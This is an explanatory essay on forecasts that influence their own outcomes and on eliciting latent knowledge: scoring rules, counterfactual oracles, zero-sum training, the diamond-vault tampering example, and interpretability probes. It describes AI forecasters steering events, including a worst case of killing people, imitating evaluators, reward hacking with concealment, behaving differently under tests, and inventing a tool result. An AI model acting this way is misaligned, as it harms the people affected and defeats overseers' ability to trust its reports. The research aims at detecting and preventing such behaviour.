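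Weak influence can still matter for rare events. Suppose the fixed point is 10% and each percentage point added to the report raises the event's chance by 0.2 points. The system gets its best expected score by reporting 0%, although the event's actual chance is then 8%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under the Brier score, with randomly chosen linear influence. In 948 cases, the Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of them. The strength of the influence correlated only weakly with this distance (0.31). The location of the fixed point had a stronger effect.

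### Reshaping the score

For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a curve whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. The exponential curve G(r) = e^(Kr) has G′/G″ = 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 50, the system in the fuel example does best by reporting 42%, which makes the chance of a shortage 41%.

Achieving this accuracy makes the incentives very uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to G″, which with K = 50 is about 4,200 times larger near two thirds than near one half. A model trained on this score might forecast badly near 50%, where errors barely lower its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

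With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength. For three outcomes, the curve G becomes a bowl above the triangle of possible forecasts. To keep the error small, the bowl must curve sharply in every direction relative to its steepness, including sideways along a contour line. This is possible only where the contour is a tiny loop, but the contours cover the whole triangle, so most of them are too long and too straight. A forecaster can then shift its report along a contour, losing little expected score, and use the false report to push the outcome toward a more predictable one.

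### Several truthful answers

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and the chance of a run becomes

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Reporting 100% has the lowest possible expected Brier loss, 0.054, because it makes a run 94.6% likely. Reporting 10% or 90% has an expected loss of 0.09.

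Even if a trainer managed to restrict the system to fixed points, the system could truthfully report a 10% chance that the bank fails, after which the bank would probably survive, or a 90% chance, after which it would probably fail. The Brier score gives both reports the same expected score. An exponential score favors 90%, or 10% if the designer reverses the curve. Rewarding truthful reports therefore doesn't determine which outcome the system should bring about.

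### Making the world easier to predict

A forecaster can also influence an event through actions other than its report. Under the Brier score, a system that has reported 90% scores 0.8 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't, so it has a reason to help bring the event about. It can also do this without lying, by arranging the outcome first and then truthfully reporting 100%. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the worst case, in which a system has a reason to kill people because the dead are much easier to predict than the living.

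Whether training teaches a model to do this depends on where the outcomes come from. A new report can't change the outcomes of past events, so training on them doesn't directly reward influence. But if a trainer publishes each report, waits for the outcome and then applies the basic policy-gradient update, the update will on average raise the actual expected score, including the part that comes from influencing the event. In the fuel example, it would push the reports toward 0%.

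Hudson lists other ways the behavior could arise. A model might search possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep the models that score best on live predictions, which favors models that steer events. A model trained only on past events might also generalize badly and start influencing events once it can.

### When a belief changes the truth

Philosophers have studied a version of the problem in which a belief affects the facts even if nobody reports it. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves describes a man who is about to leap over a chasm and whose chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every credence is then a fixed point, and accuracy alone favors certainty of either success or failure.

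In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. Each comes out with probability 1 − c/2, where c is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected Brier loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can then predict this perfectly, so her only loss is 1 point for denying the child in front of her.

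Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) considers a sentence that is true exactly when a person's credence in it is below 50%. The lowest Brier loss comes from a credence of 50% in the sentence, which makes it false, and 100% in its negation, for a total loss of 0.25. Any pair of credences that adds up to 100% has a total loss of at least 0.5. Maximizing accuracy therefore seems to require credences that violate the laws of probability.

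One response is that beliefs should fit the evidence, so Emily isn't justified in denying what she sees, even if denying it makes her more accurate about something else. Treating fixed points as honest reports applies the same standard to forecasts. A forecaster's report should match the facts as they will be after the report is made, even if another report would score better.

### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine for forecasters who fail an audit, and assumes that larger misreports are more likely to fail. Suppose the expected fine in the fuel example is (k/2)(r − 0.4)². Under the Brier score, the best report is then 0.4 − 0.1/k, or zero if that is negative. It is 30% when k is 1 and 39% when k is 10, but no finite k brings it to 40%. Chan's solution is to replace the score with a flat fee, so that the fine is the only part of the pay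 the forecaster can affect and the best report is exactly 40%.

The remedy assumes that auditors can tell how far the report is from the true probability, but people usually need a forecaster because they don't know that probability. Chan also points out that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

The audit must also compare the report with the right probability. In another of Chan's examples, some of a candidate's supporters stay home after a forecast that the candidate is nearly certain to win. Under Chan's formula, a candidate who would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning has only a 64% chance after a forecast of 90%. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the chance that results from it, is about 78%. Chan counts 90% as the truthful report, so the audit would penalize a forecast of 78%, even though that is the one readers could rely on.

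### Training that ignores the report's influence

A trainer can also leave a report's influence on the outcome out of the training signal, for example by retraining the model repeatedly and each time treating the latest outcomes as if the report had not affected them. If the system in the fuel example starts by reporting 0%, the chance of a shortage is 20%, so it learns to report 20%. That report raises the chance to 30%, the next raises it to 35%, and the reports approach 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that gradual training of this kind also leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

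If people react strongly against the forecast, full retraining may never settle. For example, if a report of r makes the event's chance 1 − r, a report of 20% leads to a report of 80% after retraining, which then leads back to 20%. Smaller updates would settle at 50%.

When there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the system reaches. In the bank example, a system that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. An accident of initialization may therefore determine what happens to the bank, even though training doesn't select that outcome to improve the score.

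*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its published answers. Developers couldn't choose between versions based on those effects either. The predictor would also learn to answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely a shortage would be if a newspaper reported the predicted chance as 50%.

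A separate program would then look for a report that matches the predictor's answer. In the fuel example, where publishing 0%, 50% and 100% leads to chances of 20%, 45% and 70%, it would publish 40%, because the predicted chance would then also be 40%. If several reports matched, the program would choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, mainly safety. If none did, it could publish one that comes close. The proposal is theoretical, and its safety depends on the assumption that training doesn't accidentally make dangerous predictors much more common.

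Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to leaving any choice between fixed points, because a capable system could learn to steer the choice toward outcomes it prefers. Heitzig proposes that the system report a range set by a rule fixed in advance. For simple questions where the response to the forecast is well behaved, the range runs from the event's chance without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating reaches from there. If the chance of a shortage is 30% without a forecast and repeated updating from there reaches 40%, the system would report 30% to 40%.

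In the bank example, if the chance of a run is 30% without a forecast, the range would be 10% to 30%. This excludes 90%, although a forecast of 90% would also prove accurate. Heitzig offers a second version that includes every fixed point, but here it would have to cover at least 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to depositors. Heitzig also notes that proper scores are poorly suited to eliciting ranges.

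### Scoring only the reports nobody reads

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle". From time to time, a device erases the report before anyone sees it, and the grader scores the system only in those cases. An unread report can't influence the event, so an ordinary proper score again rewards truthful reporting. In the fuel example, the system does best by reporting 30%, the chance of a shortage when there is no forecast.

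The grader has to observe the outcome after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment without having read the answer. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is erased, since the first oracle would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's forecast. A chatbot that answers the same question for many people has a similar problem, because erasing one answer leaves all the others. If the device erases 1% of reports, the trainer also needs a hundred times as many questions to get the same number of scores.

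Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong world. Once people have read the forecast of 30%, the chance of a shortage is 35%. But people may want this kind of answer when they ask for a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks about future risks hopes that the prediction will prevent itself from coming true.

A simpler version asks the model to suppose that its answer will have no influence, without erasing anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests such questions but warns that if the supposition contradicts the model's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer may seem valid.

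### Forecasts that depend on the response

Boeken and colleagues remove the influence by asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can truthfully say that there will be many cases without social distancing and few with it. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several pollution scenarios. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. It fails if, for example, a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home without an order.

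Ordinary proper scores still fail, because the forecaster can influence which response people choose. Suppose a company can launch one of two products and will pick the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company launches the first, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% and 25%, the company launches the second, so the false forecast for the first is never tested, and the expected loss is only about 0.19.

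Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to score only the gap between the report and the true chance, leaving out the loss that comes from unpredictability. With two independent outcomes x₁ and x₂ under the same report, their formula for the Brier score amounts to multiplying the two errors:

(x₁ − r)(x₂ − r).

Its expected value is (f(r) − r)², which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. In the fuel example, the expected loss is 0 for a report of 40% and 0.04 for a report of 0%. The grader needs at least two comparable outcomes, such as outcomes from two similar cities where newspapers publish the same forecast, so the method doesn't work for one-off events. It also rates all fixed points equally, and it doesn't check forecasts for the product that the company never launches.

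An older remedy, from Chen and colleagues in 2011, is to choose the response partly at random and divide each score by the probability of choosing that response. Every response then counts equally in the expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. But the decision maker must be willing to choose every response some of the time, including terrible ones. If the company launches the worse product 1% of the time, the scores from those launches are multiplied by 100, which also makes them very noisy.

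### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster that steers the company toward a more predictable product raises the others' scores along with its own, so it gains nothing. The company takes the most favorable forecast it receives for each product and launches the product that looks best. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters have the same information, then in every equilibrium the company launches the product it would choose if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that product are honest. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum score can achieve this.

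The same idea works in the fuel example. If the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasters' reports, each forecaster's best report under this payment is 40%, whatever the other reports.

The assumption that forecasters have equal information matters because a forecaster that knows more than its rivals about one product expects to beat them by more if the company launches it. That forecaster therefore has a reason to make the product look attractive. Hudson leaves this case to future theoretical work.

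Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated decision with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training signal included the networks' influence on the decision. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions. Their forecasts became less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With networks trained on the zero-sum score, both forecast accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced steering that a network had already learned. This training worked best when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the network.

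GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each report's score. If the trainer scores every report in the group against the same outcome, this step has the same form as Hudson's payment, and it cancels the reward for influencing the event when the reports are close together. It doesn't cancel that reward if the trainer scores each report against its own outcome, as it might in a simulation.

A trainer could check this on a language model by drawing the outcomes at random from the fuel formula. If the trainer draws a separate outcome for each report, the theory predicts that training will push the reports toward 0%. If the trainer instead publishes one report from each group and scores the whole group against the resulting outcome, without dividing by the standard deviation, the reports should settle near 40%.

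### Paying for good decisions

When a forecast guides a choice, the person asking may care more about the choice than about the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. The client always follows the recommendation. If the client pays the expert according to the prediction's Brier score, the expert prefers an action that is certain to go badly over a better one with an uncertain result.

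If a payment never rewards a bad recommendation, it can provably strictly reward the expert for predicting only one thing about the result, which is its expected value to the client. It can't also reward an honest probability of a particular disaster, because the expert would then be tempted to recommend actions that make the disaster easy to predict.

The payments that work give the expert shares in the result. Suppose the result is worth y to the client, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each share pays y, and the price of a share rises steadily from 0 as the expert buys more. An expert who buys r shares receives

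r·y − r²/2.

The expert does best by buying until the price of the next share equals m, the expected value of y, so the purchase reveals m. The expert's expected profit is then m²/2, which is largest for the action that is best for the client.

For an action that either succeeds (x = 1) or fails (x = 0), doubling this payment gives 2rx − r², which is the RLCR reward. In RLCR, the action is the model's choice of answer, and it succeeds if the answer is right. In the company's case, the expected reward is 0.25 for honest forecasts that lead to the first product, and about 0.06 for steering the company to the second.

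The client has to put a value on every result in advance, which is difficult when a decision affects many people in different ways. Boeken and colleagues show that the client can also get honest probabilities if it knows that the best action is better than any other by at least some minimum amount. It can then add a proper score too small to outweigh that difference.

Payment in shares also doesn't solve the fuel problem. If the grader records a shortage as x = 1 and uses the reward 2rx − r², the expected reward is 0.4r. This reward is higher when a shortage occurs, so the system does best by reporting 100%, which raises the chance of a shortage to 70%.

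## Questions whose answers nobody can check

The methods so far all rely on somebody recording an outcome, even if it arrives late, contains errors or depends on the forecast. For some questions nobody can record one, because the evidence people can check would look the same whether the answer was yes or no. A proper score can then reward only a forecast of that evidence, or of what people conclude from it.

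### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a plan of action, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The plans operate the vault's machinery in combinations that people can't follow, so people judge only the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good on video as one that stops a thief.

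Suppose that for one such plan the predictor has a credence of 10% that the diamond will stay in the vault and 99% that the camera will show it there. If a trainer scores forecasts of the video with a strictly proper rule, the predictor maximizes its expected score by reporting 99%. That report is truthful about the video, but it doesn't reveal the predictor's 10% credence that the diamond will stay in the vault.

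The trainer could ask about the diamond instead, but the people who record the answer watch the video, and they will record a yes whenever the camera shows the diamond. Reporting 10% has an expected Brier loss of 0.802, while reporting 99% has an expected loss of 0.0099. So even though the question is about the diamond, the score rewards the system for reporting the chance that people will say yes.

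The correction for random grading errors doesn't help, because the predictor can foresee which videos will fool people, and peers who watch the same video will make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but warn that a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

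"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. The title, often shortened to ELK, names the task of getting a model to report such information, which is "latent" because it is hidden from the people who ask.

### Two reporters with the same training record

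The trainer can't score answers about undetectable tampering, but can start with simpler cases whose answers people can check. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people understand everything it does, and some cases could include tampering so clumsy that anyone would notice. The trainer adds a second output to the predictor, called a "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The trainer trains the reporter on the simple cases and hopes that it will also answer honestly in the difficult ones.

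Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator turns this into "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The "human simulator" infers what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video, and reports that conclusion.

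The table gives some illustrative probabilities. The translator reports the figures in the middle column and the simulator those on the right.

| Case | Chance that the diamond is there | Chance that people will say it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a quiet night | 99% | 99% |
| Training: a thief leaves with the diamond in full view | 1% | 1% |
| Training: a thief covers the lens with an obvious drawing of the diamond | 2% | 2% |
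| Later: tampering that people can't detect | 10% | 99% |

Switching to another proper score doesn't help the trainer tell them apart. Let y be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if not, and let v be 1 if the evaluator says yes and 0 if not. The trainer can only calculate S(r, v). If the verdicts are right in every training case, v equals y, and so

S(r, v) = S(r, y)

for every report r and every formula S. The reporters also give the same r in these cases, so the log score, the Brier score and any asymmetric score all reward them equally. Adding more cases of the same kind changes nothing.

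Cases where the verdict is wrong would distinguish the reporters, but they would favor the simulator. Suppose one training case in 1,000 contains tampering that fools people, with the probabilities in the last row. The translator's average Brier loss is then higher than the simulator's by 0.001 × (0.99 − 0.10)², or about 0.0008. Under the log score, the difference is about 0.0022. These penalties are small, but they consistently discourage honest reporting.

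### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as causal influence diagrams, in which circles are facts about the world, squares are an agent's decisions and diamonds are its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a circle to a square means the agent observes that fact before deciding.

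In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make a good guess about it. But the developers have no record of the sunshine, so the diagram can't have an arrow from the sunshine to the reward. The same kind of arrow is missing in the vault example, because the reward there depends on the evaluator's verdict, which depends on the video.

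An AI can know more than the people questioning it, even if both receive the same data. For example, a drone's operator might see all the readings from its laser scanner but be unable to tell from them what lies ahead.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Their "honest" is therefore close to what writers on scoring call "truthful". If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. The same is true if a referee overrules accurate linesmen because they sincerely but wrongly believe the linesmen were bribed.

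One referee lacks information, and the other has a mistaken view of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, an agent's honest answers are always true if it observes enough to settle the question and is capable enough. Even a less capable agent does best by answering honestly if it is rewarded for true answers. Developers can therefore reward honesty without access to the agent's beliefs if the evaluator knows the truth.

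Their agents give one answer instead of a probability, so the honest answer about the diamond is "no" when the credence is 10%. The equation above shows that asking for probabilities doesn't remove the problem.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Random grading errors change which probability an agent should report to maximize its expected score, but they do little harm when the agent gives a single answer instead. An agent that is 95% sure of a yes should still answer "yes" even if the evaluator misjudges 5% of questions at random.

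Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it gets the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration, and they prove that every such agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. The reward is 1 for matching the verdict and 0 otherwise, so an agent that answered honestly where the verdict was likely to differ would get less expected reward than it could, and wouldn't be robustly capable.

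This result covers only agents that earn the maximum possible reward, so it is weaker in practice than the word "every" suggests. If one vault case in 1,000 fools people, an honest agent earns only about 0.1% less than the maximum. Real training rarely gets that close to the maximum, so it might still produce an honest agent.

The proof also assumes that the best answers vary with the circumstances and that an answer doesn't influence the events the reward depends on. It therefore doesn't cover forecasts that change what they predict.

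### When the evaluator is always right in training

The main theorem covers a trainer who has avoided all such mistakes. Suppose the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an "evaluation simulator" instead of an honest agent. (This is the human simulator again, except that the evaluator need not be a person.)

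To prove this, Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that understands the world correctly and always aims to match the evaluator's verdict. It earns the full reward in training, where the verdicts are true. In the other situation, where the evaluator is wrong, it knowingly gives the same wrong answer. Its training record is as good as an honest agent's, so a method that judges agents only by that record cannot rule it out.

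In their example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct using an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. Later the agent receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent that learned to recognize correct code rejects it, while an agent that learned what the engineer would say accepts it, even though the two agreed on all the earlier code.

Some of the theorem's assumptions make the developers' task easier. The evaluator reasons from an accurate model of the world, and the agent has the same concepts as the people who question it. Christiano and colleagues consider the possible mismatch between a model's concepts and ours a crucial part of the problem. The theorem shows that training can fail even when the concepts match.

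The assumption of indifference is much more open to dispute. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem does not depend on how likely each outcome is, so it would hold even if the simulator appeared in only one training run out of a million. Under the theorem, training may still produce an honest agent, but the developers cannot be certain that it will.

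Training methods favor some solutions over others, even among those with the same reward. Christiano and colleagues find it initially plausible that training would favor the translator, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to express it. But the translation could be complicated if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, and imitating a human evaluator might then be easier. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which there is one coherent scenario where training produces the simulator. A developer who would accept a method that usually works needs to know how often training produces the simulator.

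### Testing whether honesty carries over

Friedl and colleagues point out that nobody rewards a model for its answers after training, so any honesty it learned in training has to persist without rewards. Experimenters can test whether it does only by using questions they can answer and hiding the answers from the method being tested.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing detection methods. Each example includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred, and the method has to decide whether the outcome was real or the measurements had been manipulated. The paper's techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

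The same year, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then looked for the right answer using probes, small models that read information from a larger model's internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the models' truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

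The 75% is encouraging because ELK requires the same kind of generalization, from easy questions to harder ones where the model's answer is false. But the researchers had planted a simple error with an obvious trigger. A model that imitates human judgment might not separate the false answer from the true one so clearly.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was answering in an unusual way, without working out the right answer. Their method detected untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the same idea for the vault. The camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and a monitor would raise an alarm if the predictor predicted the same picture for a different reason. A false alarm does little harm if people can then reject the plan, but the monitor needs a good explanation of the normal reason.

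*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good the evaluator is for each example. After training, the user asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. If the model has learned how verdicts change as evaluation improves, it might extrapolate to an evaluator better than any it has seen. But no training example shows an ideal verdict in a case where all the real evaluators would be wrong, so the theorem's ambiguity remains.

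*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, "honest" persona that comments on what the model just did. The researchers tested it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in its reward and to conceal this. The persona detected the exploits with 96% accuracy. In many cases it also listed them when activated in an empty conversation, a situation its training had never covered. An outside observer couldn't have guessed these fictional flaws, so the persona must have drawn on something the model had learned. The researchers concede that some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable, since another model wrote the training examples.

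### Reading beliefs from internal activity

The impossibility theorem concerns methods that judge an agent by its behavior. A trainer who can read the model's internal activity might distinguish a translator from a simulator even if they give the same answers.

Ordinary probes can have the same problem. A trainer fits a probe to cases with known answers, often with the log score, and in those cases "the diamond is there" and "people will say it is there" are both right. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no known answers. It searches the internal activity for a quantity that behaves like a probability of truth, in that its values for a statement and its negation add up to one. But a sensible evaluator's verdicts would also meet this condition. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method and another probe and found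 that both failed to generalize in very basic ways.

A probe can be useful even without a general solution. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. A trainer could use such a probe to flag high scores that the model may not have earned honestly, but the probe doesn't supply the missing probability about the diamond.

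### Turning internal activity into words

Since May 2026, much of this work has used natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes. One copy of a language model turns an activation, a long list of numbers recording part of a model's internal activity, into a written explanation. Another copy receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. The trainer rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to know what the activation means.

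Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with the tool identified the motivation only 12–15% of the time, but auditors limited to other interpretability tools did so less than 3% of the time. Neither group could see the training data used to instill the motivation.

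The explanations also suggest that models often recognize tests without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behavior during coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A model that can tell when someone is checking could be honest then and imitate the evaluator at other times, so good behavior on checkable questions is weaker evidence than it seems.

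Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model doesn't state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. It had picked up information that it didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much more accurate from the text alone, so the information was latent only for the smaller model.

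Another test examined cases where Qwen3-8B couldn't complete a clerical task because a tool was broken, and invented a result without saying so. Some explanations of the model's activity contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggests that it represented the result as invented.

### Why the explanations can be wrong

The reconstruction score resembles the score on the camera. It rewards an explanation for helping to recover the activation, which the trainer can check, and people hope the explanation will also be true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) state that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, though they found that explanations became more informative as training went on.

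*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an explanation can score well on reconstruction while containing a false claim. In a test with a stand-in for the reconstructing model, explanations were enough to pick out the right activation from 40 candidates in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. When the researchers changed one claim in each explanation from true to false, the success rate was 94.9%. The change increased the angular reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while using an explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Such a score therefore gives the model almost no incentive to get an individual claim right.

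More training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations revealed less about a book's period and about the reasoning behind answers to math problems. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have replaced details useful to an auditor.

They also tried directly rewarding true claims in the explanations and penalizing false ones, with another language model as the judge. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague and noncommittal. The judge could check only claims about the text the model had read, so whether the improvement extends to claims about the model's own reasoning again depends on whether training on claims people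 can check generalizes to claims they can't.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) concludes that it is better to change the model under study, by training simple readers together with it so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activity. This training requires facts that the trainer already knows, so the method again relies on generalization for facts that nobody can check.

Anthropic advises looking for themes across many explanations instead of trusting single claims, and confirming those themes by independent methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve and test methods that inspect a model's activations, because people may catch fewer problems by reading outputs and written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is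 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Even a reliable explanation wouldn't normally give a probability. It might reveal that the predictor expects tampering, which would be enough reason to reject the plan, but it wouldn't show whether the predictor's credence was 10% or 30%.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues hope to make honesty part of a system's design. Their 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, has a world model that produces theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent uncertainty explicitly, and the system has no goals of its own. It treats a sentence in a document as evidence that someone wrote it, and separately estimates how likely the sentence is to be true. It can then give "the inspector will say that the diamond is there" a probability of 99% and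 "the diamond is there" a probability of 10%.

This removes any motive to please the evaluator, but Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. Such a system still has to learn what a question refers to. Suppose that in every case its data settle, the diamond was in the vault exactly when careful inspectors said it was. The system could then take "the diamond is there" to mean that the diamond is in the vault, or that careful inspectors would say it is. Both interpretations fit the data, and they give different answers only when a plan would fool the inspectors.

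A defender can answer that such a system would favor one interpretation over the other, because it weighs theories by how plausible they were at the outset as well as by how well they fit, and most people would find it more natural for the word "diamond" to refer to a diamond. The system can also average over both interpretations instead of picking one. The table shows its answer about the vault for different weights.

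| Weight on the literal interpretation | Reported chance that the diamond is there |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 98.1% |

Even the middle answer would be a useful warning, because it is far below the 99% forecast for the camera. But the warning disappears if the system gives the literal interpretation almost no weight. A proper score can't correct that weight using the checkable cases, because both interpretations earn the same score on all of them.
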